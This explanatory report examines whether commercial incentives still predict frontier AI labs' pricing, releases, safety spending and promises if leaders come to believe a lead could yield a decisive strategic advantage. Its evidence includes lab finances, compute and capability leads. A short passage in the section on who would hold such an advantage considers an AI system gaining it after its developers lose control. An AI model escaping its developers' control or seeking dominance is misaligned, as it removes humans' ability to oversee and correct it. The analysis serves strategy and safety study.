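# Do commercial models of frontier AI labs still predict their conduct when a decisive strategic advantage appears possible?

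## What frontier labs are and what the question asks

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines "frontier AI" as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so a company that stops improving its models drops out of the group. The labs have customers, investors, competitors and very large bills, and forecasts about AI often assume that they will keep behaving like other companies in that position. The question is whether that assumption still holds once a lab or a government believes that a lead in AI could bring military or geopolitical dominance.

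### The companies

Five American developers have the most computing power: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers all five. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while the other three belong to larger firms with other sources of income. The developers with the most computing power do not necessarily have the best models.

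At least six Chinese companies are close behind the American leaders: Alibaba, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax. In August 2026 the German broadcaster DW put the gap at a few months. The Chinese companies are much smaller businesses, however. According to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group estimated annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, against about $4 billion for ByteDance, the highest of the Chinese six. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts investment in China's AI build-out at 15 to 20% of the American level. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) still treats the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers in principle, because they compete globally on capability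 with far fewer resources.

### How a lab works

A lab first has to raise capital. The largest ones are planning data centers that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can draw on a parent company, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for selling shares on the stock market. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it had by then raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic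 is the responsible development of advanced AI.

The biggest expense is computing power, or "compute", which comes from large fleets of specialized chips. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, by comparing their peak speeds. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million units. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million units, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, though the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially rough. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million units could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, at the same time.

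OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and instead rent it from cloud companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and are also its investors, customers for its models and competitors in AI products.

Labs first use the chips to train models. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters), which determine how it responds to what a user types. Training finds good values for these weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training process compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This is repeated an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training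 strengthens whatever led to success. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, it found that final training runs, which produce the finished models, took a small share of research computing at all three. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to explore and nobody ahead of it to copy, so it must spend heavily on experiments.

The same chips can run finished models for customers, so each lab has to divide its capacity between the two uses. Epoch AI reads the reported figures as showing that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic leaned further toward research in the first half of 2026, with less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill going to serving customers.

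Labs mainly sell access to individuals, who pay a monthly subscription, and to businesses, which connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay by use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not anyone uses it.

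Most of the Chinese companies release many of their models as "open-weight", meaning they publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Open-weight models are hard to earn money from, because any cloud company can offer the same model at a lower price. Zhang reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese summary of research by Epoch AI, that within a day of Z.ai releasing one such model on August 26, 2026, 12 other firms were selling access to it. Twenty days after the release there were 26, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter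 had fallen from 88% to 22%. Publishing weights also affects safety, because a skilled user can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

A lab can benefit from a model without selling it. Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model, whether or not customers can use it too. CNAS lists it as a fourth market for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments, and one that outsiders find harder to observe. Much of this use is programming and research. Coding agents, for example, are models that write and test software with little supervision. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a running overview of the industry, OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of these agents roughly every month, with use valued at the prices outside customers pay.

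Labs also have options between keeping a model inside the company and selling it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had discovered a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and withheld it from public release. Anthropic instead gave access to a selected group of technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. It later released a public version called Fable.

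Internal deployment matters to the question mainly because it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. At present, people direct the research and models assist them. If models took over more of that work, each generation could speed up the development of the next, and the first lab to reach that point might gain a growing lead over the others. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this process, which he calls "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

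Labs have also written safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Usually, the lab tests a new model for some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and if the model reaches a set threshold, the lab commits to stronger protections before going further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Each lab writes its own framework and can revise it.

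### The question as one of prediction

Frontier AI labs have set prices, released some models and withheld others, hired safety researchers, made promises and quarreled with governments. They have done nearly all of this while competing for customers and capital. A commercial model draws on this public record to predict a lab's conduct from revenue, costs, competition, capital and reputation. But some of the most important forecasts concern a different situation, in which decision makers think a sufficient lead could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Expected power over rivals would then give decision makers reasons to act that have little to do with expected revenue.

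A little notation makes the gap plain. Let *C* be some piece of conduct, for instance that a lab puts its best model on sale within three months of finishing it. Let *M* stand for competition in the market, and *D* for a belief among those who decide that a lead could bring dominance. To the extent that *D* has not yet taken hold, the record is evidence about

P(*C* | *M*, not *D*),

the probability of the conduct under market competition alone. The forecast needs

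P(*C* | *M*, *D*).

The two numbers may be nearly equal or far apart, and more data on the first will not settle the second. Inferring the second from the first requires some reason to think that whatever produces the conduct now would still produce it then, or that the new incentives would favor the same conduct. A cashier who has handled small sums honestly for years offers some evidence about how he would treat a fortune, but how much depends on why he was honest. Some of the people who run the labs may also hold belief *D* already, in which case an observer would have to work out which parts of the labs' record came from which motive.

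Several common claims about the future depend on the answer, including the claim that labs will sell their best models. Forecasters rely on it when they judge what AI can do from the models on public sale, since that evidence would be out of date if a lab kept its best work internal. Investors rely on it more directly. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must expand its customer base and revenue rapidly to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and that plan depends on the company continuing to want customers.

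Many people also expect labs to fund safety work, because customers want reliable products and an accident would be costly. Regulators rely on these incentives when they try to influence labs through the market. CNAS recommends disclosure rules, clearer legal liability, insurance and government purchasing to turn demand for safety into a commercial incentive. Such measures influence a lab as long as it needs buyers, insurers and investors.

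People choosing a safety strategy, such as joining a lab's safety team, campaigning for legislation or brokering an agreement among companies, have to judge whether labs will keep their published promises under pressure. This judgment matters most for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will accept the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry does.

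All of these depend on the expectation that the labs will stay in private hands. If a government took one over, or controlled it through contracts and rules without changing who owned it, the company's past conduct might be a poor guide to what the new decision makers would do. The Cairo Review describes a continuum of state control, from licenses for computing power and rules on priority access to outright seizure.

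The question concerns an advantage that *appears* possible because people act on what they believe. Leaders of a lab who are convinced that a six-month lead will be decisive will act accordingly even if they are wrong, while prices and release dates will stay the same if such a lead is within reach but nobody has noticed. Beliefs can also differ between actors. A chief executive may see a product where a defense ministry sees a weapon, and a rival government may react to intentions that no one has. According to the Cairo Review, for example, if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will take every tie between an American lab and its government as proof of containment. Evidence about what decision makers think is therefore relevant, along with evidence about what the technology can do.

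Four kinds of present evidence are relevant: the prices labs charge and the models they release or hold back, what they spend on safety, what has happened to their voluntary commitments, and their dealings with governments. Formal models of races help explain how a larger prize affects competitors' incentives. There are also historical precedents in earlier companies whose technology became strategic while they were still selling it.

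## The commercial model of a lab, and when its evidence carries over

A commercial model of a lab rests on five assumptions. The first is that the lab tries to raise its enterprise value, roughly what a buyer would pay for the whole business. The second is that this value comes from customers and investors. The third is that the market will still exist in later years, so a good reputation has lasting commercial value. The fourth is that the owners will keep what they build. The fifth is that the state acts as a regulator and a customer, and does not want the company for itself. These assumptions lead to fairly definite predictions about prices, releases, safety spending and promises, and most of the predictions match the labs' accounts for 2026. But the match is weaker evidence about the labs' future conduct than it looks, because the assumptions could fail if decision makers came to expect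 a decisive strategic advantage.

### What the assumptions predict

In theory, a business is worth the cash it will bring in over its life, with later cash counting for less. A lab that maximizes this value will accept years of losses if it expects bigger profits later, so heavy losses are not evidence against the commercial model. Such a lab will also abandon products that cannot cover their costs. OpenAI's video app Sora became a viral hit, but CNAS recounts that it flopped as its computing costs exceeded its revenue.

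OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which weakens the assumption about enterprise value. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse. They could use the same freedom to give up revenue for safety, or to keep a model for their own use in a race they thought they had to win. Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little power to stop them. Under the terms Anthropic filed, the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust will be able to elect a majority of the board. Investors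 can still influence the company through the price at which they supply capital, but much depends on what the founders want.

Customers influence a lab's prices and release dates more than its other decisions. When several labs sell similar models, each can take business from the others by charging less, so prices fall toward the cost of running the model. A lab with a clearly better model can charge a premium, but not for long. CNAS expects a stronger private model and a comparable open-weight one to appear within a few months of any leading release. The commercial model therefore predicts quick releases. If competitors will catch up six months after a lab finishes a model, delaying its release by three months loses the lab about half of the income from the premium.

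A lab of this kind spends on safety until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar in sales, avoided lawsuits and cheaper capital. How much it spends depends on its buyers. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often know little about a product's dangers and do not bear all of them. When a lab uses an AI model internally, no outside buyer can demand safety. The commercial model predicts that a lab will spend generously to prevent failures that a paying customer would notice, such as unreliable code, and too little to prevent shared hazards, the risks of catastrophe that one lab's speed imposes on every lab.

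Whether a lab keeps its promises depends on how long it expects the market to last. Suppose that breaking a promise gains the lab *g* once, and then costs it *r* in lost business in every later year. Suppose also that each year there is a chance *h* that the market ends, for instance because one competitor wins outright. Leaving interest aside, the expected number of later years is (1 − *h*)/*h*, so the lab keeps its word if

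*r*(1 − *h*)/*h* > *g*.

Let *g* be 5 and *r* be 1. A lab that puts *h* at 5% expects that breaking the promise would lose it business for 19 years, so it keeps the promise, while a lab that puts *h* at 50% expects to lose business for only one year, so it breaks it. The commercial model assumes that *h* is small, and predicts that labs will keep the promises their customers care about and drop some that have become expensive. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ads in ChatGPT would be a "last resort", but the company introduced them in February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the company expected them to bring in $1 billion a year.

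Secure property encourages spending that takes years to pay off. Owners who expect to keep their business can build for the long term and sell cheaply today to win customers for later. If they feared that the state would take their data centers, they would build fewer of them and take profits early.

The assumption about the state predicts that a lab will obey rules when fines and lost contracts would cost more than obeying. It will delay a release if a regulator insists on tests, lobby for rules that are cheaper to follow, and treat a quarrel with a ministry as a risk to sales. Anthropic's prospectus fits this prediction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the listed risks include the Pentagon, the reputation of chief executive Dario Amodei, and the possibility that Anthropic's own technology could threaten humanity's existence. But companies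 list risks partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the list is poor evidence of what their leaders fear.

### How well the model fits the money

The price of AI has fallen much as the commercial model predicts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

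The timing of the fall in cost is more informative than its size. The cost of a given level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level was new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology drive the price down. But cheaper technology would lower prices under almost any theory of what labs want. A reader of the article also objected that companies running at a loss are subsidizing their users, so investors may be covering part of the cost. CNAS adds that the nominal price of using a model has held fairly steady in recent years, so customers have received much of the gain as better models at similar prices.

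Price cuts that a lab makes to win customers are clearer evidence of competition. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI regained momentum in the same period with new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

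The two companies' results for the third quarter look very different:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable, as Dina points out. Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales of access to its models as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain deals made through partners. The margins exclude stock-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI, and Anthropic's margin also excludes charitable charges. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought on short contracts, which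 costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

In May 2026 CNAS judged that frontier models were probably unprofitable once research and training costs were added to the cost of running them. Anthropic's adjusted profits, which exclude stock pay, suggest that at least one lab can cover all these costs. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its adjusted costs, and investors have to supply the rest. Both companies fit the commercial model, since it allows a lab to accept losses now to gain customers later. But losses are weak evidence for the model, because a lab that cared only about winning a race would also lose money.

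Spending on computing power is ambiguous in the same way. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the amended prospectus, says Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Some $213.8 billion of the total comes with exit rights or unmet conditions, such as a partner finding financing. About half of the spending falls after 2030, which suggests that Anthropic expects to own and run a large business then, but a company that wanted to dominate its rivals would also order as many chips as it could. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that spending on computing power is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, and either motive could explain those rates.

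Investors' behavior favors the commercial model. 吕 reports that after Anthropic's growth slowed, some current and prospective investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of about $2 trillion. OpenAI reportedly lowered its own target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A wider fall in technology stocks contributed, but investors were also asking how long it would take to recoup the enormous computing costs. They would have had less reason to worry about this if they had thought they were buying a share in a decisive strategic advantage.

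The labs have not always fitted the commercial model this well. In 2019, according to CNAS, Altman said that OpenAI had "no current plans to make revenue" and would one day ask its AI how to earn a return for investors. By 2026 OpenAI was cutting prices, selling advertising and preparing to list its shares. Most of the evidence for the commercial model therefore comes from a few recent years, after OpenAI's conduct had already changed a great deal.

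### Why a good fit can fail to carry over

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time used large statistical models, estimated from past data, to advise governments. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation.

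Lucas looked at why such a pattern might exist. Firms that see the price of their own product rise may mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand, and produce more and hire more people. They can make this mistake only while the inflation surprises them. If a government raises inflation year after year as a matter of policy, firms learn to expect it and stop hiring in response, so a pattern that was real disappears when the government tries to use it.

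The argument, now known as the Lucas critique, applies well beyond inflation. People's behavior depends on their aims, constraints and expectations, so a regularity observed under one set of incentives can fail when the incentives change. To predict behavior under the new incentives, an economist has to start from what the change does not affect, which for Lucas meant people's tastes and the available technology. Some regularities still hold after the change, either because the new incentives favor the same conduct or because the change is small.

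For a lab, the expectation that matters is *q*, the believed chance that a lead would prove decisive. All five commercial assumptions depend on *q* to some degree. As it rises, a lab's leaders have more reason to value power over rivals alongside enterprise value. Investors may pay for a chance of winning, whatever the sales figures. Reputation is worth less because the market seems likely to end sooner. A government that shares the belief has reasons to want more than a regulator's role, which makes the owners' property less secure. A forecaster who extends today's record to a time of high *q* assumes that none of this would affect what the lab does.

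### Two labs with identical records

A small example shows how completely the record can mislead. A lab has finished a new model. Selling it earns 10, in billions of dollars, say. Keeping it for internal research earns nothing now but adds 5 percentage points to the lab's chance of leading. Let *W* be the prize, meaning what a lab would gain from a decisive lead, measured in the same units as revenue. The extra chance of leading is worth 0.05 × *q* × *W* to the lab, so it keeps the model only if

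0.05*qW* > 10, that is, only if *qW* > 200.

Suppose two labs face the same market, but the low-prize lab values the prize, *W*, at 300 and the high-prize lab values it at 3,000. Each lab would earn 10 by selling the model, and the table shows what keeping it would be worth instead.

| Believed chance that a lead is decisive (*q*) | Low-prize lab (*W* = 300) | High-prize lab (*W* = 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
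| 0.05 | 0.75, so it sells | 7.5, so it sells |
| 0.5 | 7.5, so it sells | 75, so it keeps the model |

While *q* is 0.05, both labs sell every model they finish, so an observer could watch a hundred releases and find no difference between them. When *q* reaches 0.5, the high-prize lab stops selling and the low-prize lab continues. The high-prize lab's threshold is a *q* of 200/3,000, or about 7%, so it was close to stopping all along. The low-prize lab's threshold is about 67%.

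A different kind of choice would help the observer, though a hundred more releases of the same kind would not. Suppose both labs had also finished a minor model that would earn only 5 on the market but was just as useful for research. At a *q* of 0.05, the low-prize lab would have sold it, since 0.75 is less than 5, while the high-prize lab would have kept it, since 7.5 is more than 5. Cases where a lab gives up little revenue for a large research benefit can therefore reveal motives that ordinary sales hide, so the models that labs withhold from sale deserve a close look.

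The example is simplified. A lab can sell a model and use it internally at the same time, so the 5 points have to represent how much selling would reduce the lab's chance of leading. Selling might divert chips to customers or let competitors learn from the model's answers. The chance of leading also depends on what competitors do, which formal race models take into account. *W* is also subjective. A leader might set it at zero because they find world domination abhorrent, or very high because they dread a rival's victory, even if they don't want to rule anyone.

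### What does not depend on *q*

A defender of commercial forecasts can reply that some constraints on a lab stay the same whatever anyone believes about a lead. A lab that wants to dominate the world needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and cash, and so does a lab that wants to sell subscriptions. For now, customers supply much of the cash.

This reply changes the example. Suppose a lab earns 10 by selling its model and spends it on computing power that adds 3 points to its chance of leading. Keeping the model then gives a net gain of only 2 points, so the lab keeps it only if 0.02*qW* exceeds 10, or *qW* exceeds 500. The high-prize lab's threshold rises from about 7% to about 17%, and the low-prize lab sells at every *q*. If the computing power added 5 points or more, both labs would always sell, and even a lab with no interest in money would sell as a business does.

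How much the need for cash restrains a lab depends on its reserves and the length of the race. At the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, Nolan reports, and its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate it could run for about two years without any revenue. The estimate is rough, since some of those expenses were not paid in cash, computing bills are growing, and lenders might withdraw the credit. Still, Anthropic could afford to hold back one model for six months. OpenAI has less freedom because investors already cover more than half of its adjusted costs. Cash would restrain either lab much more in a five-year race than in a short one.

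The money also need not come from customers, because an investor or a government that thought a decisive lead was possible might pay for the research directly. A lab needs cash at any *q*, but it may depend on customers for it only while nobody else will fund the lab.

Chips and power are firmer constraints, since belief alone cannot produce them. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and CNAS notes that data center companies must seek cheap energy and permission to build. Some of Anthropic's partners also rely on outside financing, and Anthropic warns that tighter credit could delay or reduce the computing capacity they supply, or make it more expensive. A lab that suddenly decided to race could move its existing chips from customers to research within days, but adding many more would take far longer.

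Staff are a less certain constraint. OpenAI's stock compensation came to $2.6 billion in one quarter. That stock rewards staff only if it keeps its value, so a lab that turned away from the market might have to reward its researchers in another way. Some might stay because they shared the lab's belief in a decisive lead, though others might leave because they objected to pursuing one.

The prediction that carries over best is that labs will keep seeking chips, electricity and capital, and bargaining with whoever controls them. The second best is that they will sell something, which holds as long as they need revenue and nobody else will fund them. The cost of a given level of AI performance should also keep falling as the technology improves, but customers will benefit only if labs still compete for them.

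The prediction that a lab will promptly sell its *best* model is much less secure. A lab could pay its bills with older models and keep the newest for research. On safety, a lab at any *q* has reason to make its own models do what it intends, but less reason to pay for protections meant mainly to reassure buyers. Promises backed only by reputation are the least secure, because none of the physical constraints forces a lab to keep them and their commercial value shrinks as the expected life of the market shortens.

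## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and when one appears possible

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could follow if machines became far more intelligent than people, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" that would enable its holder to achieve complete world domination. Wealth, allies and soldiers count as well as technology. An actor can have this advantage without using it. From 1945 until 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. It either lacked a decisive strategic advantage or had one and chose not to use it.

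What counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from existing and future attacks. For example, a country that could destroy its rival's cities but not stop the rival's missiles would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

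A decisive strategic advantage is easy to confuse with lesser leads such as a market monopoly, a first-mover advantage or a benchmark lead, but a lab could have all three and still have to obey its government. A company with a monopoly can raise its prices without losing many customers, but it has little power outside that market, and a court can break it up. A first-mover advantage is a head start in customers and experience, but competitors may catch up. A benchmark lead is only a higher score on a standard test.

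*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, describes a concept closer to Bostrom's. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that widens through its own effects and increasingly limits a rival's ability to compete. A large lead that rivals are steadily closing does not qualify. The author's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, sets the threshold at an income 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing. Even a lead that large need not bring domination. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons still deter an attack.

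### Who would hold it

In principle, a company, a state or an AI system could hold a decisive strategic advantage. A company would find it hardest to hold one alone. A lab has no army, and the government it would have to defy has power over its staff, bank accounts and data centers. The lab would need that government's help, or a technology powerful enough to prevent the government from stopping it. A state already has armed forces and diplomats, but the people who understand the models work for the labs, which is one reason a government might want to control a lab.

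An AI system could hold the advantage itself if its developers lost control of it, in which case the lab that won the race would lose out too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states have reason to fear a rival's very capable AI whether or not the rival keeps control of it, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the rival threaten other states' survival. An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world, for instance by destroying a society and itself with it.

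The founders of an American lab may therefore care most about their lead over another lab in the same city. The Pentagon has more reason to care about the lead over China, and may not mind which American company provides it.

### From a lead to domination

The claim that a lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage has four premises:

1. A lead exists.
2. It grows, or lasts long enough to use.
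3. Its holder can convert it into military or political power.
4. Rivals cannot catch up, steal the technology or strike first.

For a lab that already leads, *q* is the believed chance that its lead would prove decisive. It is the product of the probabilities of the last three premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Someone who puts the chance of the lead lasting at 50%, of conversion at 50%, and of rivals failing to stop it at 20% gets a *q* of 5%. Someone who puts all three at 80%, which is still short of certainty, gets 51%. These are almost the same two values as in the earlier example of the low-prize and high-prize labs, where the high-prize lab sold every model when *q* was at the lower value and kept its best one when *q* was at the higher.

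In practical terms, an advantage "appears possible" to a decision maker once *q* is high enough to change what they do. For the high-prize lab, that threshold was about 7%, so its leaders could change course while thinking that a decisive lead was very unlikely.

### How large the leads are now

The leading American labs are close in capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind on 166 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by November 11. A new record within weeks of a tie suggests that the leads among these companies are short.

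Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, so the other 29 days reflect the time since then rather than any new achievement by the leaders.

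The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, one of the abilities with the most direct military use. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months.

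None of these figures directly measures the American lead over China. Amazon's Ergo is American, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, suggests that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private. The paper puts the American lead at several months or more but describes such estimates as uncertain. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lead that matters for a decisive strategic advantage is between each side's best models, including those used only internally, and a lab could be further ahead than any public index indicates.

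### Whether a lead grows

Recursive self-improvement is the usual reason for expecting a short lead to become a long one. The best public evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

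The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

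Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." A company would redact such details whether it was protecting its sales or a strategic lead.

Faster progress at one lab lengthens its lead only if rivals do not speed up as much. Suppose a lab is 3 months ahead, and call the progress that either side makes in a month at its original speed one step. The lab is then 3 steps ahead. If it multiplies its speed by *a* and its rival by *b* for 6 months, the gap in steps becomes

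*G* = 3 + 6(*a* − *b*),

and the rival, moving at its new speed, would need *G*/*b* months to reach the point where the leader now stands.

| Speeds over 6 months | Leader's steps | Rival's steps | Gap in steps | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the leader's doubles | 12 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Leader's doubles, rival's rises by half | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Both double | 12 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |

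If only the leader's speed doubles, its lead triples to 9 months. If both speeds double, the gap in capability is unchanged, but the rival can cross it in half the time. In the third case, the gap in capability doubles, but the lead in months grows by only a third. If the rival's speed had risen by two-thirds, the lead would have stayed at 3 months.

Which column matters depends on what the leader wants to do. It may need a large gap in capability to break into the rival's computers, but it could use that gap within days. It needs time to build a fleet of drones before the rival catches up, and a general acceleration shortens that time.

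A leader with more chips might keep its rivals from matching its speed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay published by the research organization Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. It argues that the United States can tolerate a slowdown in frontier research because this advantage matters more than its lead of a few months. Bogaart and colleagues report a similar imbalance, with 72% of the world's AI computing power going to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China's chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, partly because the most advanced chips require a machine that only one company, based in the Netherlands, can make.

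Research speed grows less than proportionally with the number of chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the same rule suggests that a project with the full ninefold advantage might work three times as fast. No company has that advantage, which belongs to a whole country whose labs compete for chips, and only a government could pool those chips.

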